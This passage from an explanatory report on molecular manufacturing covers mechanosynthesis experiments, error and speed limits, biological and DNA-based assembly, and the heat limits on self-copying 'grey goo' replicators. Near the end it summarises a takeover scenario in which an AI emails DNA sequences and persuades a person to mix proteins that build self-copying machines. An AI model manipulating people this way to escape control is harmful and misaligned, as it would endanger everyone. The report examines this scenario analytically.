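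They also pressed a tool against a carbon pair already in place. The new pair bonded to the old one, forming a chain of four carbon atoms with both ends attached to silicon. This matters more than the X for whether machines could build diamond, because a diamond grows by forming bonds between carbon atoms. The table shows a sequence of four transfers that ends with two such chains side by side.

| Transfer | Successes | Yield | Chance that every transfer so far succeeds |
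|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 83% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 70% |

The yields don't include preparing the sites. In nine of the 24 failures, the tool took a hydrogen atom from the surroundings instead of releasing its carbon. Heat is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures at 4 kelvin, because by the spring formula an arm sways only about a ninth as far at that temperature as at room temperature. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool may bend sideways, the probe may be slightly out of position, or the hydrogen may jump across by quantum tunnelling. A factory at room temperature would have to deal with all of these problems as well as heat.

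### Whether the products are what they seem

The researchers can't see directly which elements they have placed, so they infer it from changes in how the tool images the surface and from comparisons between images of the product and simulated ones. Alonso Perez and colleagues, who don't discuss the Ottawa work, give a good reason for caution. In 2014 the Nottingham group published AFM images with bright lines exactly where it expected hydrogen bonds (weak attractions between molecules). It later became clear that a flexible molecule on the tip can produce such lines even where there is no bond.

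Another CBN paper, from July 2026, makes the identification of the carbon pair more convincing. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) put acetylene on bare silicon and used electrons from an STM to strip its hydrogen, which should leave a carbon pair. They found three new features that could change into one another but never back into acetylene, as expected if all three were the same carbon pair in different positions. One of these features matches the arrangement that Cowie and colleagues made mechanically.

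The four-carbon chain has no such independent check. Its image broadly matches the simulation but lacks a dark line that the simulation shows. Cowie and colleagues attribute the difference to limited resolution. Their calculations also give the chain a much lower energy than the alternatives. They have probably identified it correctly, but the evidence is weaker than for the pair.

### One tool, two reactions

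The same tool performed far worse on silicon with no hydrogen covering. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report that it deposited its carbon pair in only 107 of 197 trials (54 per cent). In many of the others, it kept its carbon and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Even when it deposited the pair, the carbon could settle in any of three arrangements. The team could rarely plan more than about five steps. At 54 per cent a step, five in a row would succeed about one time in twenty.

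The cause seems to be that the competing bonds are close in strength. When the probe draws back, either the bond between the carbon and the germanium breaks or the bonds between the silicon and its neighbours do. Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which bonds more strongly to the carbon pair, and shortened the molecule's legs so that it could attach in fewer ways. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and never left its carbon behind. The researchers used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in sequence, cutting an L shape into the surface.

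The success at 77 kelvin matters because liquid nitrogen can cool a machine to that temperature, whereas 4 kelvin requires liquid helium. Even a perfect refrigerator would need about 80 kilowatts to keep Drexler's one-kilogram factory at 4 kelvin, compared with about three kilowatts at 77. But all the published carbon transfers took place at 4 kelvin.

Calculation alone would not have predicted these yields. The original tool gave up its carbon pair 93 per cent of the time at prepared sites on hydrogen-covered silicon. But the calculated strengths of the carbon–germanium and carbon–silicon bonds differ by only about one per cent, and the carbon–silicon bond is the weaker one, which suggests that the tool should often have kept the pair. The nine-tool set of Freitas and Merkle rests entirely on such calculations, so it may not perform as predicted. Many of its reactions have much larger energy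 differences and should be easier to predict, but someone will still have to measure the yields.

### From four transfers to four million atoms

A yield of 93 per cent per step is excellent in chemistry, but it is far too low for a long sequence of steps without repairs. The chance of 100 successful steps in a row is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07 per cent.

Building Drexler's four-million-atom arm two atoms at a time would take two million transfers. For half of all arms to be free of faults, no more than about one transfer in 2.9 million could fail. The overall failure rate in the four-transfer sequence was about one in 15, which is about 200,000 times too high.

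Even the perfect scores leave a lot of uncertainty, because a tool with a true yield of 99 per cent would complete 100 trials without a failure more than a third of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that failures were as rare as one in 2.9 million, researchers would need almost nine million successes in a row.

If the microscope could detect every failure, undo it and try again, completing 100 steps at a 93 per cent success rate would take about 108 attempts on average. Inverted-mode STM can already inspect each result by imaging it with a fresh molecule. Blue and colleagues also corrected one mistake by picking up a loose silicon atom left on the surface. When Barrera and colleagues remove the wrong hydrogen, they can sometimes move the reactive site to the adjacent atom. The 2017 experiment showed that a tip can put a missing hydrogen atom back.

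Misplaced carbon is harder to correct. The carbon pairs stayed intact for days to weeks under the microscope, and the stability that would help a finished product also makes mistakes persist. MacLean and colleagues found that pulses of at least 4.2 volts can switch a pair between arrangements, and they suggest using this for corrections, but nobody has shown that it would work reliably next to a half-built structure. If the four-million-atom arm were built at the present failure rate, no more than about one failure in 200,000 could be beyond repair, so nearly every kind of failure would need a remedy.

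Speed is just as big a problem. Neither Barrera and colleagues nor Cowie and colleagues report how long a transfer takes. Each transfer requires finding a tool, removing its cap, lining it up and taking several images, so ten minutes is a reasonable guess and may be optimistic. At that rate, two million transfers would take 38 years of continuous work, compared with two seconds at Drexler's million operations a second. Testing would also be slow, because nine million trials on one microscope would take more than 160 years.

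Better software and faster scanning could greatly reduce the ten minutes. At one transfer per second, the arm would take 23 days. But an operator who takes an image after every attempt can't get close to a million operations a second, and without the images, the operator couldn't make repairs. The experiments therefore provide no evidence yet for Drexler's figure, which depends on much smaller machines that rarely need to check for errors.

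### Smalley's objections after the experiments

Smalley's "fat fingers" argument was already weak, and these experiments refute it as a general claim. A single tool moving in a straight line placed two carbon atoms at a chosen site, and nothing had to hold each surrounding atom. The experiments also refute the claim that this kind of controlled chemistry needs water or enzymes, since they took place in a vacuum.

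The "sticky fingers" argument holds up a little better. The tool released its carbon in more than nine out of ten trials on prepared sites, so sticking can't be a fundamental barrier. But on bare silicon it often kept its carbon and pulled away a silicon atom too, which is the sort of trouble Smalley had in mind. *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on a cryonics website, concludes that both finger problems were "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". The essay is right on this point, though cryonics supporters have an interest in the answer because they hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients.

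Smalley's best argument was that pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee the reaction you want. The bare-silicon trials illustrate this, since the same tool and the same approach led to two different reactions about equally often. Drexler had replied that a designer could change the reactants or their surroundings. The Ottawa team did both, and the remedy worked in the cases they tried. Covering the surface with hydrogen made the tool give up its carbon, and changing one atom in the cage, along with the legs, made it remove silicon.

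Unlike the biphenyl experiment of 2000, these reactions also needed no current when the bonds changed. Electricity still removed the iodine caps, and in the carbon experiments it prepared the sites too, so the sequence isn't yet entirely mechanical. That hardly helps Smalley's case, because a machine could use electricity for those steps.

It is still unclear whether the list of reliable reactions will be "very, very short", as he suspected. So far, the designed tools have removed hydrogen from silicon, removed silicon from silicon, attached carbon to silicon and attached carbon to carbon. The calculated route to diamond has 328 steps, many of them variations on a few basic reactions. The Ottawa team has published no reaction on a diamond surface. *Mechanosynthesis* reports that conference abstracts point to work on carbon pairs that carry hydrogen, which would lengthen the list. Such pairs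 have two different ends, so a tool would have to control their orientation.

### What the published roadmaps still require

Freitas and Merkle (2006) list three long planning reports in *Nanofactory Roadmap*, a web page last updated in May 2025. One proposes a complete research programme to develop a diamondoid nanofactory. The other two survey the technology for a "molecular workstation", a laboratory instrument for diamond mechanosynthesis. Each report has a first date between 2008 and 2010 and a second date of 2025, so the plans are much older than the experiments.

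*Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, by Wang, compares the published results with the first workstation report. Wang estimates that CBN Nano Technologies has met 60 to 70 per cent of the requirements for an early tool system, including precise positioning, clean building sites, activated tools and reactions at zero voltage. He was an early investor in the company from which CBN grew, and he counts some requirements as met by inference. The estimate is plausible for the instrument, but it doesn't measure how close anyone is to a nanofactory. Wang lists diamond surfaces and several tools working together among the weak points.

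Nobody has yet built upwards in three dimensions. The longest carbon structure is four atoms long and lies flat across a gap between rows of silicon, whereas even a tiny diamond needs carbon atoms with bonds in four directions. Alonso Perez and colleagues at Nottingham also aim to build upwards. They made a triangle of three copper atoms by dropping them from a metal tip, and they have tentative evidence of a four-atom copper cluster that isn't flat. With their tips, reliable deposition of one atom after another was "the exception rather than the norm", so the Ottawa tools are much more reliable.

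Each tool molecule also works only once, then stays on the surface while the microscope moves to a new one. Ordinary chemistry can supply plenty, since a milligram contains about 10¹⁸ molecules, but the microscope has to reach them. One of the team's microscopes could scan an area of 10 by 7 micrometres. If the tools were 100 nanometres apart to keep their images separate, that area would hold about 7,000 of them, and building an arm with four million atoms would use up nearly 300 such areas.

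Disposable tools would be a worse problem for a factory. Each tool molecule weighs about 20 times as much as the carbon pair it delivers, so placing a kilogram of carbon would require about 20 kilograms of tools made elsewhere. The tools in Freitas and Merkle's calculations would avoid this because the machine recharges them from simple gases. Alonso Perez and colleagues write that tips that can be restored after each use are "particularly sought after" throughout probe microscopy.

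The published experiments also include no array of probes working in parallel, and only one tool reacts at a time. The team hasn't made a moving part such as a bearing, gear or gripper, so it hasn't tested Drexler's predictions about friction and sticking. The apparatus can't make any of its own parts, so its closure is zero.

The project's history gives a rough idea of the pace of human research. By Wang's account, its predecessor already had two employees in 2009, and the Canadian government later agreed to contribute $40 million. The first paper on removing hydrogen with the new tools did not come out until December 2025. Carbon chains followed within six months, which looks quick, but the publication dates don't show when the team did the work. Much of the earlier effort went into designing molecules, making clean probes and learning to recognise the products. A second team could now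 copy the published methods.

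## Cells, proteins and DNA as builders

A bacterium, unlike the microscopes in Ottawa, makes all of its own parts from little more than sugar, salts and water, often in an hour or less. Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* that decades of interest in "hard" nanomachines have produced few working ones, whereas tiny self-copying machines are very common in biology.

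In Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation (2014), Adam Marblestone, who now heads the research organisation Convergent Research, treats biological machines as a proof of concept for "roughly analogous, although not completely analogous" capabilities. The difference matters for making computers because cells mostly make more cells.

### How a ribosome builds a protein

A cell stores its instructions in DNA, a long molecule in which the order of four chemical letters determines the order of the amino acids in each protein. To make a protein, the cell first copies the relevant stretch of DNA into a similar molecule, messenger RNA. The copy then goes to a ribosome, which Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* describes as "two wads of proteins and RNA". The ribosome builds the protein as follows:

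1. It grips the messenger RNA so that three letters are exposed. These stand for one of the 20 standard amino acids.
2. Small adaptor molecules drift in and out at random. Each has three letters at one end and the corresponding amino acid at the other.
3. If an adaptor's letters pair with the exposed ones, it stays, and the ribosome bonds its amino acid to the growing chain. Otherwise it usually falls away.
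4. The ribosome moves three letters along and repeats the process until it reaches a stop signal. It then releases the chain.

A bacterial ribosome can join up to about 20 amino acids a second, and it inserts the wrong one roughly once in several thousand. At one error in 5,000, about 94 per cent of proteins with 300 amino acids would have no errors.

Letter pairing alone isn't selective enough to achieve this. The ribosome checks each adaptor twice and spends energy between the checks, which makes the second check independent of the first. If each check let through one wrong adaptor in 70, the two together would let through one in 4,900. Drexler's first paper on the subject, *Molecular engineering* (1981), gives the general rule that the final error rate is roughly the raw error rate multiplied by the share of errors that inspection misses. He notes that some cells copy DNA, which gets more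 checking, with only about one error in 100 billion letters.

| Process | Steps per second | Errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa microscope placing carbon pairs | about 0.002 (a guess) | 1 in 15 |
| Bacterial ribosome adding amino acids | 20 | 1 in several thousand |
| Bacterium copying its DNA | 1,000 | 1 in a few billion |
| Drexler's mature nanofactory (calculated) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

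Cells therefore show that a machine can check every step and still work quickly, which the Ottawa microscopes can't yet do. The checking is quick because it is part of the chemistry, so nobody has to stop and take a picture. But it works by testing whether two molecules fit together, and there is no equally simple test for whether a carbon atom is in the right place on a diamond.

### A tonne of bacteria in 20 hours

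The proteins in a bacterial ribosome contain about 7,500 amino acids, so a ribosome working at full speed needs about six minutes to make another set of these proteins. It also has to help make the rest of the cell. The fastest-growing strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* double in about 20 minutes.

One such cell weighs about a picogram, a trillionth of a gram. A tonne is 10¹⁸ times as much, and the base-2 logarithm of 10¹⁸ is just under 60, so growing a tonne of bacteria from a single cell would take

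60 × 20 minutes = 20 hours,

if food, space and cooling kept up. The 20-minute figure already assumes rich food. In a broth with ready-made amino acids, the cell has less to make for itself. On sugar and mineral salts alone, it takes about an hour to double, and the tonne would take two and a half days. A nanofactory might face the same trade-off, since simpler feedstock means more processing for each copy.

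In a real vat, oxygen usually runs short first. A litre of warm water exposed to air holds only about seven milligrams of oxygen, which a dense culture uses up in seconds, so operators have to keep blowing in air and stirring. A good industrial tank can dissolve about six grams of oxygen per litre per hour, enough to grow roughly six grams of cells (dry weight). Bacteria that double every 20 minutes add mass at a rate of about twice their own weight per hour, so the tank could support only about three grams of them per litre at that speed.

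Cells are about 70 per cent water, so a tonne of them contains about 300 kilograms of dry matter. That tonne would need a tank of about 100,000 litres and would give off about 2.5 megawatts of heat. This is 2.5 kilowatts per kilogram, more than twice what Drexler calculated for his nanofactory.

Beyond that point, growth is no longer exponential, because a fixed supply of oxygen produces a fixed weight of new cells per hour, however many cells are in the tank. Fast-growing *E. coli* also turns surplus sugar into acetate, which slows its growth. Operators therefore add the sugar gradually and accept doubling times of several hours.

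More tanks would get around all of these limits. Bacteria make almost everything inside their own cells, but they don't make the tanks, pumps or cooling pipes that keep a dense population growing.

### Electronics assembled on DNA

Cells contain no transistors or metal wires, so making computers with biology requires using its molecules to arrange other materials. The most developed method is DNA origami. Bradford and colleagues explain that it starts with a long strand of DNA, the scaffold, and adds many short strands called staples. Each staple sticks to two distant parts of the scaffold and pulls them together. A designer can choose staples that fold the scaffold into almost any shape, usually about 100 nanometres across, and can attach a protein or a piece of metal at a chosen point. Bacteria can mass-produce the DNA.

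Many DNA-origami structures fail to form or are lost in purification. *Correlation of precisely fabricated geometric characteristics of DNA-origami nanostructures* (2025) reports yields of 54 to 59 per cent for four shapes, compared with 50 to 90 per cent in other studies.

The most impressive electronic results are still from 2020, when researchers used DNA to line up carbon nanotubes for transistors. One team spaced the nanotubes 10.4 nanometres apart, with an assembly yield above 95 per cent. The finest wires on leading chips are more than 20 nanometres apart. Another team made working transistors from nanotubes arranged this way. It first had to rinse off metal ions that came with the DNA, which improved the key measures of performance more than tenfold. Changing the gate voltage by 100 millivolts then changed the current by a factor of ten. The theoretical minimum voltage for that change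 in an ordinary transistor at room temperature is about 60 millivolts.

*Programmable self-assembly for scalable molecular electronic architectures* (2025) describes smaller devices, in which DNA positions a single molecule to bridge a gap between two electrical contacts. About 60 per cent of the gaps were bridged, compared with a few per cent using older methods. One wafer had 16 devices. If each had a 60 per cent chance of working, all 16 would work about once in 3,500 attempts. A modern processor has tens of billions of transistors, so it would need a much higher success rate. The devices also conduct poorly. By the paper's figures, a bridged gap has a resistance of about 1.3 billion ohms, and an empty gap's resistance is only about 80 times higher.

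Wires have been another weak point. *Molecular Origami*, a 2025 review, describes gold wires 10 nanometres thick and 130 nanometres long that researchers grew on DNA in 2018. The wires' measured resistivity was about 1,700 times that of ordinary gold, probably in part because the metal had formed from separate pieces. *DNA mold-based fabrication of continuous silver nanostructures* (2025) describes a method of growing silver inside hollow DNA moulds to avoid gaps.

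A fourth project, described in *Scalable fabrication of Chip-integrated 3D-nanostructured electronic devices* (2025), used DNA to build upwards from a chip. DNA frames stacked into a regular lattice on gold pads, and the researchers used the lattice as a template for silica and tin oxide, a semiconductor. The devices produce a current in response to light, so they are closer to sensors than to processors.

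These projects all relied on conventional equipment to make the electrical contacts. Assembly with DNA could therefore become a useful step in a chip plant, perhaps for placing parts closer together than light can print them. But the supply of chips would still depend on how fast people could build chip plants, even if the DNA came from bacteria that double every 20 minutes.

### Shells, crystals and memory

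Diatoms are single-celled algae that build intricate silica shells with pores as small as tens of nanometres. Worldwide they make billions of tonnes of silica a year, so biology can pattern a mineral on an enormous scale. But each species makes its own inherited pattern, and nobody can make diatoms grow a chosen circuit. Silica is also an electrical insulator. Chemists have turned diatom shells into silicon by heating them to 650 °C with magnesium vapour, which removes the oxygen and keeps the shape. The product is a porous mass of small crystals, whereas a processor needs a nearly perfect single crystal.

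Some organisms grow very good crystals. Certain bacteria make magnetite, a magnetic iron oxide, in grains about 50 nanometres across and use them as a compass. Researchers have also found short protein chains that stick to one semiconductor but not another, or that make particles of zinc sulphide grow from dissolved salts at room temperature. Such proteins can control what kind of crystal forms and roughly how big it gets. But a transistor also needs insulation, contacts and carefully placed impurities, which would take many different proteins acting in the right order.

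DNA is much better at storing information than at processing it. Each letter can hold two bits, so a gram of single-stranded DNA could in theory store about 450 billion gigabytes. But reading it usually takes hours, and writing it requires chemical synthesis one letter at a time. If each letter attaches successfully 99.5 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent of strands reach 200 letters without a failure. DNA can also perform logic when strands displace one another in solution, but each operation takes minutes or longer, while a transistor takes picoseconds.

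The human brain is the most capable computer that biology makes, and it runs on about 20 watts. It takes years to grow, and nobody knows how to grow one to a specification. Its signals travel at about 100 metres per second at most.

### Drexler's staged route

In the 1981 paper, Drexler proposed protein machines as a step toward machines made of other materials. Engineers would design new proteins, bacteria would make them, and the proteins would assemble themselves into machines. The ribosome's more than 50 proteins can assemble in a test tube, which makes the plan more plausible. The paper lists natural molecules that serve as motors, bearings, cables, pumps and clamps. Machines with such parts could hold reactive molecules in place and build a second generation of machines from compact solids with strong bonds in all three dimensions.

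The second generation is necessary because protein machines need water and moderate temperatures. Drexler conceded this limitation 20 years before Smalley made a similar complaint. Stiffer machines could work in a vacuum and use fragments of molecules that would react immediately with water. They could then build even stiffer machines.

Drexler argued that anyone who thinks this is impossible has to believe at least one of three things:

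- people will never be able to design proteins,
- complex machines can't be made of protein, or
- protein machines can't build the second generation.

Chemists in 1981 couldn't predict how a natural protein would fold, but he argued that a designer only needs to find some proteins that fold predictably. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 amino acids. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ would still be available.

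He was right about this. *Protein engineering*, a status report from July 2026, concludes that researchers learned to design new proteins with useful and unprecedented properties without first working out all the physics of folding. Much of the recent progress came from AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and other AI models generate new proteins for a chosen shape or function. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that the obstacle "has melted away" after 40 years of disappointing progress.

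The second possibility also looks unlikely, since cells are full of complex protein machines. But evolution made those, and people are still far behind. Spectech, a non-profit that funds neglected manufacturing research, says in a programme description that nearly all the structures people can build from several different proteins are variations on natural ones, and that nobody can make anything as complex as a ribosome. It is developing a way to add protein blocks to a structure one at a time. Getting 50 proteins to fit together and move as intended is much harder than designing one that folds correctly. Alexis Courbet, a protein designer, said at a 2023 workshop that researchers also have limited means of measuring how well such small machines work.

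Leaving assembly to the molecules also limits what they can build. The engineer John Randall explains why in Foresight Institute's *Proceedings of the Roadmap Working Group*, a collection of papers from the workshops behind a 2007 roadmap for atomically precise manufacturing. Self-assembly tends towards the lowest-energy arrangement, and a microprocessor is far from the lowest-energy arrangement of its silicon, metal and insulation. Drifting molecules also attach to identical sites indiscriminately, so a designer who wants different parts at two such sites has to protect one of them chemically. Randall acknowledges that several rounds of self-assembly can overcome the energy problem, as they do in living things. The roadmap accordingly covered microscopes as well as proteins and DNA.

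### The missing stage

The third possibility is much harder to dismiss. The 1981 paper doesn't describe a particular reaction that a protein machine would use to build a stiff solid, and nobody has yet made a second-generation machine this way. Drexler now expects the route to take "several additional generations of materials and devices".

Marblestone has studied this part of the route most closely, and Rintamaki cites his 85-page analysis of the bottlenecks in positional chemistry, which controls where molecules react. *Molecular 3D Printing*, an entry in a catalogue of research gaps, lists the analysis as a resource and gives two main uncertainties: how well engineers can control how proteins assemble, and whether the first crude printers could help to make useful ones. DNA is easy to program but less precise and versatile than protein, so the entry suggests building with stackable proteins,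 much as DNA origami builds with DNA.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016) describes the printer as a self-assembled device that would move a tool in small steps in response to outside signals. The tool would either carry a block to its place or activate one site so that a drifting block bonds there. Each block would be about a nanometre wide and contain a few hundred atoms. Because the instructions would come from outside, the blocks could be simpler than those used in self-assembly, and a designer could use the same block in many places.

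Building with blocks makes sense because proteins are soft. Diamond is roughly 300 times as stiff as a typical protein. If a diamond arm had a stiffness of 10 N/m, a protein arm of the same shape would have about 0.03 N/m. By the spring formula from Drexler's design, the protein arm's tip would have a typical error of 0.37 nanometres at room temperature, more than twice the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms. It could not place single atoms, but it might get a one-nanometre block close enough for matching surfaces to guide it into place. DNA is even softer; proteins are 16 to 160 times as stiff, according to *Productive Nanosystems as a Milestone Toward Geoethical Nanotechnology* (Lewis, 2009). Enzymes are soft too, but they can do precise chemistry because they surround the reacting molecules and don't have to reach for them.

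Researchers have already built part of such a printer. *A DNA molecular printer capable of programmable positioning and patterning* describes a DNA sleeve that slides along a movable bar, which runs on two rails. Adding particular DNA strands to the solution moves the sleeve to a chosen position in two dimensions. A "write head" on the sleeve then triggers a swap of DNA strands that changes one pixel on the surface below. These strands are held by weak attractions. The printer doesn't add strongly bonded blocks, and it can't build another printer.

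The first printers might not have to copy themselves. The 2016 notes estimate that milligrams of material would yield about a trillion printers, all following the same signals. If each added a 300-atom block every minute, they would take about 300 years to make a gram of product, while a kilogram of printers would take a few hours. Ordinary chemistry could therefore replace self-copying at this stage, if someone could make kilograms of working printers and supply them with blocks. The product would be vast numbers of identical specks, each much smaller than a grain of dust.

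Marblestone thought a demonstration would require about $50 million over five years, split across several laboratories. Drexler suggested $10–20 million a year for three to five years. Both wanted several groups on each problem because any one laboratory's approach could easily fail. These sums are small relative to the technology's promised benefits, but most people at a workshop the two had organised thought that anything useful the first printer could make would be easier to make in other ways, which gives funders little reason to pay for it.

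The designs were still proposals seven years later, when Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) presented six of them. Most combine self-assembled blocks with a device that positions them. In one, a solution of blocks flows past a probe until a block sticks to its tip. The probe holds the block against the structure while bonds form and the remaining solution washes out, then pulls away. The blocks are spiroligomers, rigid molecules developed by the chemist Christian Schafmeister that keep their shape without having to fold. The method works at room temperature and needs no vacuum.

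The report leaves open whether these designs could make machines that do work, such as motors and gears, or only static structures such as membranes. The staged route requires machines that do work, because a printer that can make only membranes can't build further printers. Another group at the workshop sketched an artificial ribosome and admitted that, as drawn, it "cannot possibly work". They thought chemists could probably imitate some of a ribosome's basic functions within 30 years.

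A mineral might serve as an intermediate stage between protein and diamond. Silica is about 20 times as stiff as protein and forms in water, and researchers already coat DNA structures with it. A silica arm of the same shape as the one above would have a typical error of about 0.08 nanometres, half the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms. That error is still far too large to achieve Drexler's error rates, though the arm might be precise enough to begin placing small molecules. But today's coatings follow the DNA only roughly and don't put each atom in a planned position, so this stage would need chemistry that nobody has demonstrated.

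### The case for staying soft

Richard Jones, who wrote the book *Soft Machines*, thinks engineers should learn a different lesson from cells. According to Open Philanthropy, Jones, Drexler and Marblestone considered soft materials more promising, while Moriarty preferred microscopes. But Jones doubts that soft machines will lead to hard ones.

*The slow road to digital matter* argues that physics in a cell is very different from physics in a workshop. Random thermal motion (Brownian motion) dominates, surfaces attract one another strongly, and water is so viscous at this scale that nothing coasts. An engineer who copies ordinary machinery has to overcome all three effects, whereas cells use them through self-assembly and molecules that change shape.

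Random motion, for example, delivers molecules without any transport machinery. A protein drifts across a bacterium in about a fiftieth of a second. But the time rises with the square of the distance, so drifting a millimetre through the same crowded fluid would take nearly five hours. Large organisms therefore need blood vessels, and a large soft factory would need pipes.

Random motion can also drive a motor. A motor protein on a track jiggles forwards and backwards. If it uses fuel to lock itself in place whenever it happens to move forwards, it will advance without anything pushing it. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the usual fuel in cells, releases about 0.08 attojoules, or 20 times the typical thermal energy, which is enough to make backward steps rare. Such a motor does not need to be stiff or have closely fitting parts.

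Soft machines have also had more practical success than diamond machinery. Jones points to the DNA structures that Ned Seeman pioneered, the molecular motors for which Ben Feringa shared a Nobel Prize in 2016, and the particles that deliver messenger RNA in covid vaccines. Jones adds that if Drexler took the wrong lesson from biology, it isn't clear that AI will rescue his programme. That warning is fair for diamond machinery, but AI has already helped a great deal with soft machines.

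Drexler had answered one version of this argument in 1981. He wrote that evolution can only proceed in small steps, so a machine's absence from nature doesn't prove it impossible. If it did, nobody could build a useful wheel. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* already deals thoroughly with the book's objections about positioning, mechanosynthesis and error correction. Jones's points about water don't apply directly to a finished nanofactory, which would be dry inside, but they apply fully to the early stages of Drexler's route, where the machines would be wet, soft and constantly jostled.

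Soft machines can't make the best solids, which is the strongest reason not to stop at them. No known organism makes diamond, pure silicon or steel. Bone, shell and tooth enamel are tough, but processors need pure semiconductor crystals and good metal wires. In the DNA experiments, the useful solids came from nanotubes made elsewhere or from ordinary chemical treatment after the DNA step. This doesn't refute Jones, whose best examples are in medicine and who doesn't promise a soft route to faster computers.

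## Free-living replicators and the limits on their spread

A free-living replicator is a hypothetical machine that would live outdoors and copy itself like a bacterium, but be made of something much harder than protein. It would have to do much more than an enclosed nanofactory, which stays in one place, takes in purified molecules and electricity, and has a cooling system. A free-living replicator would have to get its materials from air, soil or living things, collect its own power, and withstand sunlight and weather, and every copy would have to carry the equipment for all of this. Because it would need no supply chain, the idea of such a replicator is the most direct version of the claim that machines could soon convert the matter around them.

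### From grey goo to diamondoid bacteria

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned of artificial plants that could crowd out real ones, and of tough artificial bacteria that could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. The scenario became known as grey goo. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) dismissed it as "an obsolete distraction". Drexler had concluded that molecular manufacturing doesn't need small self-copying machines and works better without them, so nobody has a reason to do the difficult engineering needed to build a runaway replicator. But he added that no physical law forbids one. His argument about incentives doesn't apply to a person or an AI that wants the machines to spread.

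The best-known recent version of the idea is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). In this scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a simple first factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. *AGI Ruin* presents this as a lower bound on what a powerful enough intelligence could do, not as a prediction of the exact course of events.

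In 2023 he wrote that he had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people object that nobody knew how to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. The new phrase is confusing, since ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, including those that link the amino acids in every protein. He means that strong bonds would hold the whole structure together, whereas a protein is a strong chain kept folded mostly by weak attractions. The difference is real, but the new wording is harder to test because it doesn't specify a material, while diamond has published tools and calculated reactions. The online supplement to his 2025 book with Soares describes the latest version of the idea, tiny factories that double every hour.

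### How heat limits speed

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) has the most detailed calculation of how fast free-living replicators could spread. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for machines consuming the living world. He starts with a replicator of 70 million atoms, enough for two robotic arms of Drexler's design and a simple computer, and estimates that it could copy itself in about 100 seconds.

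By Freitas's figures, living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. A single replicator would need 109 doublings to reach that mass, or about three hours at 100 seconds each. Freitas gets about two hours because he assumes each new part starts work before the rest of its machine is finished.

Heat makes this impossible. Drexler had estimated that chemistry designed without much regard for saving energy would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram of product. Freitas applies this figure to the whole mass of living matter:

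5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 100 MJ/kg = 5 × 10²³ joules

He assumes that the machines release all this heat during the last doubling. The Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets hotter. If T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, the last doubling takes at least

t = 5 × 10²³ ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷) seconds.

The first term in the brackets is the power the Earth radiates, in watts, and the second is the power it already absorbs from the Sun. In this simple model they balance at 281 kelvin, so any heat from the machines would raise the temperature above that. At 285 kelvin, the machines could release about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times humanity's energy use, and the last doubling would take 20 months. The table lists the results for other temperatures and for more efficient machines.

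| Average warming | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 11 days | 3 hours |
| 92 °C (water boils) | 16 days | 38 hours | 23 minutes |

Once heat limits how fast the machines can replicate, their growth is no longer exponential. They can add only a fixed mass per day, like bacteria in a tank that receives oxygen at a fixed rate. In one of Freitas's examples, with 19 degrees of warming, replicators that could double every 100 seconds reach the heat limit when they make up only 0.001 per cent of the mass of living matter. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months instead of half an hour.

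Freitas concludes that fast replicators would be detectable by their heat, while slow ones would leave time for a defence. He considers four degrees of warming to be near the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring, and he recommends using infrared satellites to watch for hot spots.

Freitas's estimate of 20 months is not a firm lower limit. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that it applies only if the replicators slow down to avoid notice, which makes little sense once they are consuming cities. Finney also questioned the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Plants use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, and at 10 MJ per kilogram the seven-month estimate would shrink to about three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

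The heat total also looks too high. Drexler's estimate was per kilogram of product, and the last doubling would make only about 6 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of machines, because most of living matter isn't carbon. That would release 6 × 10²² joules, which is much closer to the energy available, since burning all living matter would yield only about 10²³ joules. This correction divides every time in the table by more than eight, so 20 months becomes about ten weeks. Heat would still limit the speed, but the minimum time could be anywhere from minutes to months, depending on how efficient the machines are and how much warming they can tolerate.

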